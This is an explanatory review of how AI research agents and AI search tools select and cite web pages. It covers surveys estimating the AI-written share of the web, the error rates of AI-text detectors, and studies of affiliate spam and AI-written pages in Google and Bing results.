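# AI-generated pages and search spam as sources for web research agents

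## How a research agent comes to cite a web page

A research agent is a language model that searches the web over several steps, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer or report with citations. AI search tools, such as ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, work more quickly, answering a question from web results and citing the pages they used. In both cases, readers can use the citations to check the answer, so it matters what kind of pages are cited.

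The web that these systems search has changed quickly. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pages made mainly to attract visitors from search engines have been around for longer. Some pages belong to both groups, but many belong to only one, and a page in both can still be accurate.

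### From the question to the citation

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a research agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a line or two of text). A fetch returns the text of the page at one address. The agent searches and fetches repeatedly until it stops, then writes from the pages it has collected. Commercial systems add more components to this loop.

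A tour company's website carried an AI-generated blog post recommending the "Weldborough Hot Springs" in north-east Tasmania. There are no hot springs around the small town of Weldborough, but tourists turned up looking for them, as Ralphs (2026) reported for CNN in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*. Whether or not any research agent ever cited the post, it is a convenient example for following the steps that lead to a citation. Suppose a user asks where in north-east Tasmania visitors can bathe in hot springs.

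The agent first turns the question into queries. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a version in which a lead agent plans and several subagents search in parallel. The wording of the queries affects which pages the agent finds. For example, "thermal water Tasmania" could bring up pages on geology, while "best hot springs near Weldborough" favors pages that assume the springs exist.

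Next the search engine ranks pages. Google uses automated systems and human review to demote or remove sites that break its spam policies, so some poor pages never reach an agent that searches through Google. The agent receives only a few of the remaining pages per query. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits its agent to three Google results, while *DeepPlanner* (2025) describes an agent that gets ten. With a limit of three, an agent would miss a geological survey ranked fourth.

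The agent now chooses which results to open, based on little more than their titles, addresses and snippets. Rejecting a poor page at this stage takes the least computation, but agents do not reliably do it. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early agents "consistently chose SEO-optimized content farms" (sites that mass-produce pages to catch search traffic) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic then added advice on source quality to the agents' written instructions and reports that this helped, without giving figures. Some models may screen sources without being told to. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 3,996 web sources from twelve systems and found that GPT-5's sources scored highest for the authority of their author, organization and domain. They infer that GPT-5 probably screens for authority, though for language models they examined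 only the pages in the final answer, not those the model opened and discarded.

Agents sometimes rely on search snippets and open few pages. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, Yu and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-5-mini relied on snippets in 20 of 100 tasks, and one using the open model MiroThinker did so in 17, as judged by GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues instruct their agent to cite only pages it has successfully opened.

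An agent can also fail to open a page, and this may happen more often with some kinds of sites than others. In the same BrowseComp runs, CAPTCHAs and other anti-bot defenses blocked 392 of the MiroThinker agent's 4,666 steps, about one in twelve. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research which found that reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation did. If reputable sites also block research agents, an agent will lose good pages at this step but still be able to open the tour company's post.

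When a page does open, the agent usually gets an extract. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* processes a page in segments, summarizes what is relevant to the query and determines after each segment whether to continue. Zhu and colleagues have a second language model read the page and return the relevant evidence and a summary, in at most 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). This saves space, but the agent mostly receives a clean passage and a web address, so it probably misses signs of a content farm that a person would see on the page, such as heavy advertising and a missing byline.

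The agent then writes the report. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, it tags each claim with the number of the supporting page; in Anthropic's, a separate agent adds the citations to the finished report. A careful writer could still drop the tour company's post at this point if it noticed that no independent page mentions the springs, but this does not always happen. Yu and colleagues tested two report-writing frameworks on 100 tasks each and found neglected contradictions or over-reliance on particular sources in 10 reports from one and 23 from the other. Adding citations afterwards is an even weaker safeguard, because the claim is already in the text and the citing agent only has to find its source.

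### Search spam, content farms and AI-generated pages

Search engine optimization (SEO) means making a page rank higher in search results. Much of it is harmless, such as writing a clear title or making the page load quickly. SEO spam means pages that exist mainly to rank and earn money from visits, and that offer readers little value. Google uses "spam" more broadly, for any technique that deceives users or manipulates its search systems. It now includes attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers.

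An affiliate page links to products and earns its owner a commission when a reader buys something. Google treats affiliate pages as spam if they copy the merchant's descriptions and add nothing, but accepts those that offer, for example, original reviews or rigorous testing.

A content farm is a whole site that publishes cheaply made pages in bulk to attract search traffic, now often using AI. The best-known count covers only news sites. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), a tracker run by the news-rating company NewsGuard, lists 3,006 "AI Content Farm" news sites that meet four conditions: AI produces a substantial portion of the content, nobody exercises significant oversight, the site looks like the work of human journalists, and it does not disclose the AI. NewsGuard's (2026) announcement of a data feed of the same sites omits the oversight condition,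 which is the hardest of the four to establish from outside.

An AI-generated page is one whose main text a language model wrote or substantially rewrote, whether or not the text is accurate. Researchers define the term differently. Visokay and colleagues count text that a model generated or revised, which includes a lot of writing that a person drafted first.

Google does not treat AI authorship as spam in itself. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) sets out a rule against "scaled content abuse", meaning many pages produced primarily to manipulate search rankings, "no matter how it's created". The rule applies to pages written by people as well as those produced by automation, including generative AI.

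AI matters to this business because it lowers the cost of writing a page, and so the number of visits the page needs to break even. For illustration, if each visit earns one cent from advertising, an article that costs $50 in writer's fees needs 5,000 visits to break even, while one that costs five cents in computing needs five. It can then be profitable to publish a page, or even ten, on a topic that almost nobody searches for. Income hardly depends on quality, because automated advertising systems place advertisements without regard to what the site is like. NewsGuard gives the example of a site called "News 24", which published an invented story that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship. Coca-Cola was not a Super Bowl sponsor, but the story still ran beside advertisements from Expedia and AT&T.

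A low-quality page also faces the least competition on obscure topics. On a well-covered question it has to outrank hundreds of better pages, but a page about hot springs in Weldborough may have had no competitors. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe a worry among researchers and journalists that AI search tools fill such "data voids", where authoritative sources are missing, with AI-generated sources.

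Ordinary businesses face a milder version of the same pressure. Ralphs reports that the owner of the tour company told Australian television he had to keep content "refreshed and new all of the time" to compete with larger firms. He had outsourced the marketing and normally reviewed each post, but he was abroad when this one went up.

### AI-written, low-quality and false

These are three separate properties of a page, and four examples help to keep them apart.

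A hairdresser gives a language model her opening hours and price list, has it write her web page, and checks the result. The page is AI-generated, but it is also accurate and probably the best source for what a haircut costs at her salon.

By his own account, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, deliberately created the reverse case, a false page written by a human. He published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and based the ranking on a South Dakota contest that he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating it, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

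A page that reprints a camera maker's specifications above an affiliate link is a poor page even if every number is correct and no AI was used to make it, because it adds nothing to the manufacturer's own page. An agent that cites it will get the facts right, but if the agent cites four such pages as agreeing sources, it has counted one source four times.

An AI model wrote the Weldborough post and invented the hot springs it describes. The local river is freezing. The post came from a real company that sells real tours, so checking whether the publisher was genuine would not have caught the error.

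Quality has several parts. Jin and colleagues score a page's relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity, and separately its freshness, ownership, author, domain reputation and layout. A page can do well on some of these and badly on others, and what counts as good enough depends on the question. A filter that only blocked AI-generated pages would remove the hairdresser's page but leave the hot dog page in the results.

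### What an AI detector measures

Few pages disclose how they were written, so most research on AI-generated pages relies on AI detectors, which are classifiers that estimate from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. Some detectors learn the difference from large collections of human and AI writing; others measure how predictable the word choices are. Both kinds produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Products such as Pangram and GPTZero return "AI", "Human" or "Mixed".

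A false positive is human writing that the detector flags as AI, and a false negative is AI writing that it fails to flag. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, explains that raising the threshold, the score required to flag text as AI, reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Current AI-text detectors make few errors on easy cases but miss more text that imitates a particular author. The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors, in the versions available in June 2026. Of 495 human passages written before ChatGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 percent. The three missed at most 1 percent of AI text written from a plain short prompt. But when a model first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, they missed between 10 and 18 percent,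 and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand.

Results also depend on how researchers treat "Mixed" verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for GPTZero's "AI" label, but a rate about ten times higher when "Mixed" counts as AI and low-confidence verdicts are included.

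Even small error rates distort a survey. If one covers 1,000 pages, 100 of them AI-generated, and its detector flags 4 percent of human pages and misses 10 percent of AI ones, it will flag 90 AI-generated pages and 36 human ones. The survey will then report that 12.6 percent of pages are AI-generated instead of 10 percent, and more than a quarter of the flagged pages will be false alarms. Someone who knows both error rates can recover the true share: (12.6 − 4) / (90 − 4) = 10 percent. Visokay and colleagues apply a much more elaborate correction of this kind. They let error rates differ by language and type of site, and they use pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed, to help estimate the false positives. But correcting the total doesn't identify which of the 126 flagged pages are the 36 mistakes, and a research agent needs that information to decide whether to cite a particular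 page.

### Training by graded attempts

Developers train many research agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same question several times (eight in Zhu and colleagues' work), and a grader, often another language model, scores each attempt. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat choices from attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to repeat choices from those that scored below it. Zhu and colleagues repeat this for 200 rounds of 32 questions. The agent picks up habits that raise the score, including ones the developers never thought about, but training doesn't directly encourage good habits that don't raise the score.

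A citation-support reward adds more to that score when the cited text backs the claim attached to it. For this reward, Zhu and colleagues use a grader that compares the claim with the cited text alone and is instructed to disregard the source's authority.

A sentence about bathing at Weldborough that cites the tour company's post could get the top score for support. The practical questions are how often agents cite AI-generated pages and SEO spam, how much harm those citations do, and whether rewards or filters that account for the source can exclude bad pages without also excluding good ones.

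## Surveys of how much of the web is written by AI

Five surveys published in 2026 estimate the AI-generated share of the web at between 10 percent and about 50 percent. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, so the figures are more compatible than they look.

Four of the five surveys use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that captures a large part of the public web about once a month and lets anyone use the archive.

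### What each survey counted

Visokay and colleagues ran the largest survey. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. A page qualified if software could extract at least 500 characters of main text from it (about 80 English words), and 58 percent of captured pages did. They scored every page with an open version of the Pangram detector. They also scored pages containing English with Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. After correcting for both detectors' errors, they estimated the AI-written share at 23.6 percent, which is the source of the 24 percent estimate.

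For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They scored each page from 0 to 1 with the open Pangram model and counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher as AI-written or AI-edited. By that standard, the share was 10 percent in July 2026, and 35 percent among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 35 percent figure is less reliable because, according to Pew's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code. It therefore rests on at most about 1,500 pages, and dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

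Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new pages. They aimed to sample 10,000 web addresses from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, and used the first capture of each. They allowed one address per host, so a content farm with 50,000 pages on one host counts once. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page, if that paragraph had at least 100 words, through a commercial version of Pangram. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35 percent of the pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

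*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the digital marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. Graphite took 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl that had at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and the hidden markup that sites use to label articles. It ran three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) on the pages and averaged the results. The share of new articles written primarily by AI reached 35.9 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release, 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

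*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole websites. The study took 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, each with at least 15 pages of continuous English prose, scored 15 pages per site with Binoculars, and trained a simple classifier to judge each site from the spread of its scores. Using 15 pages instead of one cut the share of machine-written test sites that the classifier missed from 15.2 percent to 1.5 percent. The classifier wrongly flagged only 0.12 percent of human-written sites. One of these hosted the Bible, which scores as predictable because it appears so often in language models' training data. The classifier judged 20.9 percent of sites archived between January and July 2026 to be mostly machine-written, up from 2.0 percent in late 2022. He and Govindan call this a lower bound because free detectors miss text from the newest models.

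| Survey | What it sampled | What counts as AI | Corrected for detector error? | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Old and new pages with 500 or more characters, all languages | Generated or edited | Yes | 23.6% (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Old and new pages, English | Score of 0.2 or more | No | 10% (July 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues, dated pages | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release, English | Score of 0.2 or more | No | 35% (July 2026) |
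| Dolezal and colleagues | New pages, one per host, English | Generated or assisted | No | About 35% (mid-2025) |
| Graphite | New articles, English | Most of the text | No | 49.9% (early 2026) |
| He and Govindan | Sites with 15 or more prose pages, English | Most of the site | No | 20.9% (early to mid-2026) |

### Correcting for detector error

Correcting a survey's total takes two numbers: the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of AI-generated pages that it flags, and its specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Together with the true share, they determine how many pages the detector flags:

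flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Visokay and colleagues report that the open Pangram model caught 72 percent of the fully AI-generated English texts in RAID, a benchmark with text from many different models. It also wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages captured before 2022, so its sensitivity is 0.72 and its specificity is 0.955. If the detector flags 20 percent of a sample, the true share is (0.20 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.155 / 0.675, or about 23 percent. As a check, if 230 of 1,000 pages are AI-generated, the detector catches about 165 of them and wrongly flags about 35 of the 770 human pages, which makes 200 flags, or 20 percent.

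If the same detector flags only 10 percent of pages, the correction lowers the estimate instead, to about 8 percent. With these error rates, false alarms and misses cancel out when the true share is about 14 percent. The flagged share is too high when the true share is below that point and too low when it is above. The flagged share also rises only about two-thirds as fast as the true share.

The correction depends on knowing the detector's error rates. The false-positive rate is easier to measure, because the survey's archive also contains pages from before 2022. That rate varied a lot, and the open Pangram model flagged 28.5 percent of the pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language. The flags were almost certainly false alarms, since a newer commercial version of Pangram flagged just 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. They clustered on particular domains, which suggests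 that the open model was reacting to page templates.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody has a large collection of ordinary web pages known to be AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues had to rely on benchmarks, where the open Pangram model caught between 66 and 100 percent of English texts with AI involvement. In the example above, that range alone would put the true share anywhere from 16 to 25 percent. The model caught only 36 percent of such texts in other languages.

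Their actual method is a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the AI share together, and allows the error rates to shift once after 2021. They reran it under 16 other sets of assumptions. Every version that kept the shift and let AI use change over time put the AI share for August 2026 between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. Removing the shift gave 27.7 percent but fitted the data much worse. So 24 percent seems a reasonable central estimate, though the stated 95 percent interval (22.9 to 24.4) is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the model's assumptions.

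### Why the totals differ

The age of the pages makes the biggest difference to the estimates. In Pew's July 2026 sample, restricting the count to pages dated after ChatGPT's release raises the AI-written share from 10 percent to 35 percent, with the same detector and cutoff. Much of the web is old, and ChatGPT can't have written pages from 2015 unless someone has since revised them.

The type of page probably explains most of the difference between 35 percent and 50 percent. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026) points out that Pew's sample includes forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less use for AI than in articles. Graphite left all of these out. Dolezal and colleagues kept any page with a long enough paragraph. They also kept only one address per host, which reduces the weight of sites that publish in bulk.

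The gap between Pew's 10 percent and the 24 percent of Visokay and colleagues widens when language is taken into account. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 17.0 percent of pages with no English. Because Pew sampled English pages, its 10 percent should be compared with a figure closer to 33 percent than to 24.

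Some of that gap comes from short pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text and removed menus and other boilerplate from the rest, while Pew used the whole body text of every page. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without these two steps, their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English captures. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 percent, but 10 is below it, so something else must also contribute to the gap.

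The cutoff is one possible explanation. Pew chose a score that brought the open model into line with a commercial version of Pangram. At that score, the model flagged only about 1 percent of Pew's pre-ChatGPT pages as AI, compared with 4.5 percent of the English-only control pages in the other survey. A detector that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more AI text, but Pew did not measure how much its setup missed. If it still caught 72 percent of AI-generated pages, correcting Pew's 10 percent figure would give about 13 percent. If it caught only half, the corrected figure would be about 18 percent.

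Another weakness is that four of the five surveys use some version of Pangram. If Pangram consistently misses some kinds of AI text or flags some kinds of human writing, the error will show up in all four. Visokay and colleagues also ran Binoculars as a check, but in their most recent snapshots it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Pangram flagged. Under their model, this is because Binoculars misses most AI text on ordinary pages. That is plausible, since He and Govindan also found that it fails on text from the newest models, but it means that the 24 percent figure depends largely on one detector. He and Govindan's own count is useful here because it does not use Pangram, and it also comes to about a fifth, though of sites instead of pages.

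### Whether growth has stalled

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported Graphite's figures as a sign that AI writing had leveled off. Five months later, Visokay and colleagues found that growth was speeding up. They estimated that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

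Much of the disagreement between surveys arises because some measure the AI share of new pages and others measure the AI share of all pages. For example, a web of 1,000 pages, 100 of them AI-generated, might gain 200 pages a year, half of them AI-generated. The AI share of new pages would stay at 50 percent, while the AI share of all pages would rise from 10 percent to 16.7 percent after one year, 21.4 percent after two and 25 percent after three.

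But in this example the yearly gain shrinks (6.7 points, then 4.8, then 3.6) because the stock is catching up with the new pages. Growth can continue during a plateau among new articles, but it can speed up only if something else changes. AI may be spreading to pages that Graphite does not count, such as shop listings and pages in other languages. The figures for bilingual pages fit this, with growth rising from 2.7 points a year to 9.2. Site owners may also be using AI to revise old pages, or publishing more.

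Pew's uncorrected figures also show an acceleration. The flagged share of .com pages rose by about one percentage point every half-year from early 2023 to late 2025, and then by 2.7 points, to 9.35 percent, in the first half of 2026. This support is limited because Bestvater and colleagues used the same open Pangram model, but it shows that the acceleration is not just a product of the statistical correction.

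The late rise in flags could still be a product of the detector. In a pilot on a small part of the data, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift from one snapshot to the next instead of shifting once. The model then attributed much of the rise to a worsening detector. Its estimate of the AI share declined towards the end of the series, finishing between 9 and 22 percent, and the researchers could not tell from the data which version was right. The false-positive rate might well rise gradually if, for example, people start to write more like chatbots. But it would have to rise quite suddenly to account for the results from 2025 and 2026, and none of the surveys reports evidence of that.

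The plateau Graphite reports could hide a rising share of AI articles if publishers are getting better at disguising AI text. Graphite tested its three detectors on articles that GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from short summaries, and none missed more than 4.9 percent for any model. Epoch AI's tests of Pangram, GPTZero and a third detector found far more misses when a model imitated a particular author. Because the reported share is close to 50 percent, small changes in method can also change whether and when AI articles appear to outnumber human ones. Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), which used a single detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2 percent, found that AI articles overtook human ones in November 2024. In the newer version, they outnumber human articles only in the last quarter of 2025, at 50.9 percent, and then drop back.

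The AI-written share of the web as a whole is clearly still rising, and has probably risen faster since early 2025. Among new English articles, the share has probably leveled off near half. Graphite guesses that publishers found that AI articles do badly in search and stopped publishing them in growing numbers, but its count can't test this.

### Where AI text is found

AI text is far more common on commercial domains than on institutional ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5 percent of .com pages contained it in August 2026, compared with 20.4 percent on .net, 14.6 percent on .org, 6.1 percent on .edu and 5.8 percent on .gov. Differences in language, page length and how well linked the domains are explain part of the gap, but most of it remained when Visokay and colleagues adjusted for them. The adjusted estimates were 26.4 percent for .com, 7.0 percent for .edu and 7.5 percent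 for .gov.

Bestvater and colleagues found the same ranking at much lower levels, with about 1 percent on both .edu and .gov in the first half of 2026. Their .gov figure comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, which is too few to establish a trend. The corrected estimates do show that the share on official and university pages has more than doubled since early 2024, when both types of domain were between 2 and 3 percent.

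Visokay and colleagues also sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher when more domains link to a domain and when those domains are themselves well linked. The top tier has about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and 11.6 percent of their pages contained AI text in August 2026. The share rose with each lower tier, reaching 27.5 percent in the lowest, which contains 90 percent of all domains. Differences in language, length and type of domain explain almost none of this increase.

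The two lowest tiers account for 79 percent of the increase since December 2021, largely because they hold 71 percent of the pages. The AI share also rose faster there, by 24 points compared with 16 in the other tiers. Someone following links at random would see AI text less often than the overall 24 percent suggests, because well-linked domains get more of the clicks.

Visokay and colleagues also estimate that 30.2 percent of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, about twice the share for the shortest pages. The real difference may be smaller, because they assume that detectors are equally sensitive at every length, but detectors tend to do worse on short text.

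He and Govindan found that sites written mostly by machine are more likely than other sites to sell goods and services, and less likely to be personal or organizational. These sites are also less likely to try to keep their visitors, for instance with subscriptions, and seem to rely on one-off visits. This is what one would expect if text is inexpensive enough to produce that pages for very small audiences are worth publishing.

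Trusting only well-linked domains would not keep AI text out of an agent's sources, since about one page in nine in the top tier contains it. More importantly, it would exclude ordinary small businesses. Visokay and colleagues' examples from the two lowest tiers include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a pizza restaurant and a German hair salon, and these businesses' own sites are the best source for their prices.

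### Whether AI-generated pages are less accurate or less varied

The counts so far don't measure quality. Only Dolezal and colleagues, among the five research groups, tested for it. They measured six properties of each month's sample of new pages and checked whether each property correlated with that month's AI share.

To check accuracy, the study used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five checkable claims per page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty paid annotators then looked for evidence for and against each claim. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more refuted claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). Three-quarters of the US adults surveyed for the same paper said they were running into false information more often as AI content spread.

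This test is too weak to be evidence that AI-generated pages are as accurate as others. Each annotator checked claims from five articles, so the study covers at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. If 5 percent of claims on human pages were false and 10 percent on AI-generated ones, raising the AI share from zero to 35 percent would raise the overall error rate from 5 to 6.75 percent. Annotators checked at most about 38 claims a month, so even this doubled error rate on AI-generated pages would add less than one false claim a month, too few to distinguish from noise.

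The results also depend on the definition of an error. Dolezal and colleagues did not count a claim as false if annotators answered that there was not enough evidence to decide. Claims about the Weldborough hot springs, which don't exist, might have ended up in that category if there had been no reliable page to refute them.

The evidence on whether AI-generated pages are less varied is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close pairs of texts were. The average similarity was 33 percent higher among AI-generated and AI-assisted pages than among the others (0.070 against 0.053, where 1 means identical), and months with more AI text had more similar pages (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). AI pages may say more similar things, or they may just cover a narrower range of subjects, such as products and services. Both averages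 are very low, as expected for pages picked at random. The test does not cover the case of an agent comparing several pages on one question.

The AI pages were much more cheerful, averaging 0.70 for positive sentiment against 0.34. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in writing style, which they measured crudely by overlap in three-character sequences. They also did not find that pages had fewer outgoing links or more repetitive text as AI spread.

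All six tests are weakened by the steady growth of the AI share, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with it. The direct comparisons of AI pages with other pages, for similarity and tone, are therefore more convincing. Dolezal and colleagues give no such comparison for accuracy, which matters most for a research agent.

The surveys also don't measure whether anyone retrieves these pages. Common Crawl misses most social media and anything that requires a login. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that some paywalled sites, presumably with human writers, block it, so the archive may understate human writing. A page that nobody has visited also counts as much as a popular one. But a search engine returns only a handful of pages per query, and Graphite reports that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or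 ChatGPT. An agent could therefore see much less AI text than the surveys suggest when it researches a well-covered topic, and much more in a data void.

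## Studies of spam and AI-written pages in search results

The content of the top few search results matters more to a research agent than that of the web as a whole. Researchers began looking for spam in those results before ChatGPT existed, and more recently they have looked for AI-written text too.

### Product reviews from 2022 to 2023

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked search results for 7,392 product-review queries for a year. They made the queries by putting "best" before product categories from two public catalogs, which gave both common searches ("best headphones") and rare ones ("best anvils"). They saved the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022, and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They collected Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on. DuckDuckGo's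 results were nearly the same as Bing's, so the study in effect compares two search engines.

The collection had 6.6 million results, too many to read, so the researchers used software to measure the pages. It counted affiliate links by looking for the link formats of nine commission networks, such as Amazon Associates. It looked for signs of search optimization, such as long text, many headings and short web addresses. It also estimated text quality from the words, for example with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Repetitive text has a lower ratio.

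For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks an archive of 200 million popular pages only by how well their words match the query. Site owners optimize for Google and Bing but have no reason to do so for ChatNoir, so its results give some idea of what a search would return without optimization.

| Source of pages | With affiliate links | Reviews | Affiliate pages per 100 reviews |
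|---|---|---|---|
| Google (via Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 54 |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 71 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 69 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 46 |
| The whole archive | 2.35% | 7% | 34 |

Google's 29 percent is much higher than ChatNoir's 18 percent, but Google also returned more reviews, which often carry affiliate links. The last column roughly adjusts for this by dividing the first percentage by the second. By that measure, Google is only a little above ChatNoir, while Bing and DuckDuckGo are still well above it.

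Pages nearer the top of the results were longer and more repetitive, and carried more affiliate links. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, but this does not show that commissions decided the ranking. The correlation was calculated from 20 averages, one for each position, and individual pages varied so much that the researchers could not predict a page's rank from its links.

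The signs of lower text quality are also indirect. The higher-ranked pages were longer, and longer texts tend to have lower type-token ratios whatever their quality, because common words repeat. A careful 2,000-word product comparison could easily score lower on this measure than a careless 300-word one.

Two of the researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand, classing 11 of Google's 45 and 23 of Bing's 62 as spam or as review farms, which publish low-effort product lists in bulk. They disagreed most often over whether a site was a review farm or a magazine. Magazines were also the most common newcomers among Google's most frequent sites, which Bevendorff and colleagues take as a hint that adding a low-quality review section is profitable. Fortune (2024) describes a related practice in which a site leases space under its domain name to outside firms, which fill it with affiliate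 links. An agent that trusts well-known domains would also trust the review sections and leased pages they host.

Despite its title, the paper found that Google's results improved somewhat over the year, at least in the amount of affiliate spam. Spam sites often vanished after Google updated its ranking, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped, although it rose slowly again between updates. For most of the year, pages had about 0.20 more affiliate links with each step up the ranking, but in the last two collections they had only 0.07 more. Bing started from a higher level, and the number of links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. However, the type-token ratio got worse on all the search engines.

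According to Fortune, Google replied that the study looked narrowly at product reviews. The objection is fair, because product reviews probably attract more spam than most searches. A page that ranks high for "best headphones" earns commissions directly, unlike one that ranks high for the boiling point of ethanol. The findings do apply to an agent asked which camera to buy.

### Search quality since 2023

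Few researchers have tracked search quality over time since then. Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million Google queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024 for *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025). They took the queries from social media posts that urged people to search for something, so conspiracy theories are probably more common among them than in ordinary searches.

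Google completed three core updates (broad changes to its ranking) and two spam updates during the study. About two-thirds of the results for a given query changed from one round to the next, but the average quality score of the domains rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, on a scale where the worst domains score 0, so Google mostly replaced pages with others from domains of similar quality. Because the score applies to a whole domain, it would not reflect some improvements, such as a magazine closing its affiliate section.

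*The enshittification of online search?* (2025) compares search engines on 1,467 questions about the programming language Python, using results from October 2023. It assumes that the best advice is on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. Stack Overflow ranked first for 61.2 percent of the questions on Bing and 19.4 percent on Google, so Bing did better by this measure, the reverse of the result for product reviews. The measure is crude because it doesn't count Python's official manual as a good first result, and a single snapshot can't show a trend. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the search engine with less review spam is better for everything else.

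### AI-written pages in Google and Bing

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Graphite ran one detector, Surfer, on the English articles in those results. An article counted as AI-generated if Surfer attributed more than half of its text to AI. Surfer classified 14 percent of the articles as AI-generated and 86 percent as human-written. Among articles ranked first, it classified 7 percent as AI-generated.

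The detector wrongly flags 4.2 percent of human articles and misses 0.6 percent of AI ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the overall figure from 14 percent to about 10 percent, and the figure for first place from 7 percent to about 3 percent. However, Axios reports that Graphite measured the 0.6 percent on articles it had generated with GPT-4o. Publishers use other models and may edit the text, so the detector probably misses more of their articles, and the corrected figures could be too low.

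The share of articles that the detector judged more than 90 percent AI also varied by subject, from 4.5 percent for food to 14.1 percent for productivity. To check whether AI articles rank lower only because they appear for different search terms, Graphite took terms with both kinds of article and picked one of each at random. The human-written articles still ranked significantly higher. But they may be older and have more links, so the test doesn't establish that Google penalizes AI writing.

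The studies of Bing results classify whole websites. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) searched Bing for the titles of 2,000 articles from the how-to site wikiHow. Of the 10,232 sites with enough prose to judge, it classified 1,019 (10 percent) as mostly AI-written. A larger follow-up, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan), used 10,000 wikiHow titles and Bing results from February to August 2025, and reported that 13.6 percent of 18,169 sites were mostly AI-written. The higher percentage is not evidence of growth, because the researchers also retrained their classifier on different data.

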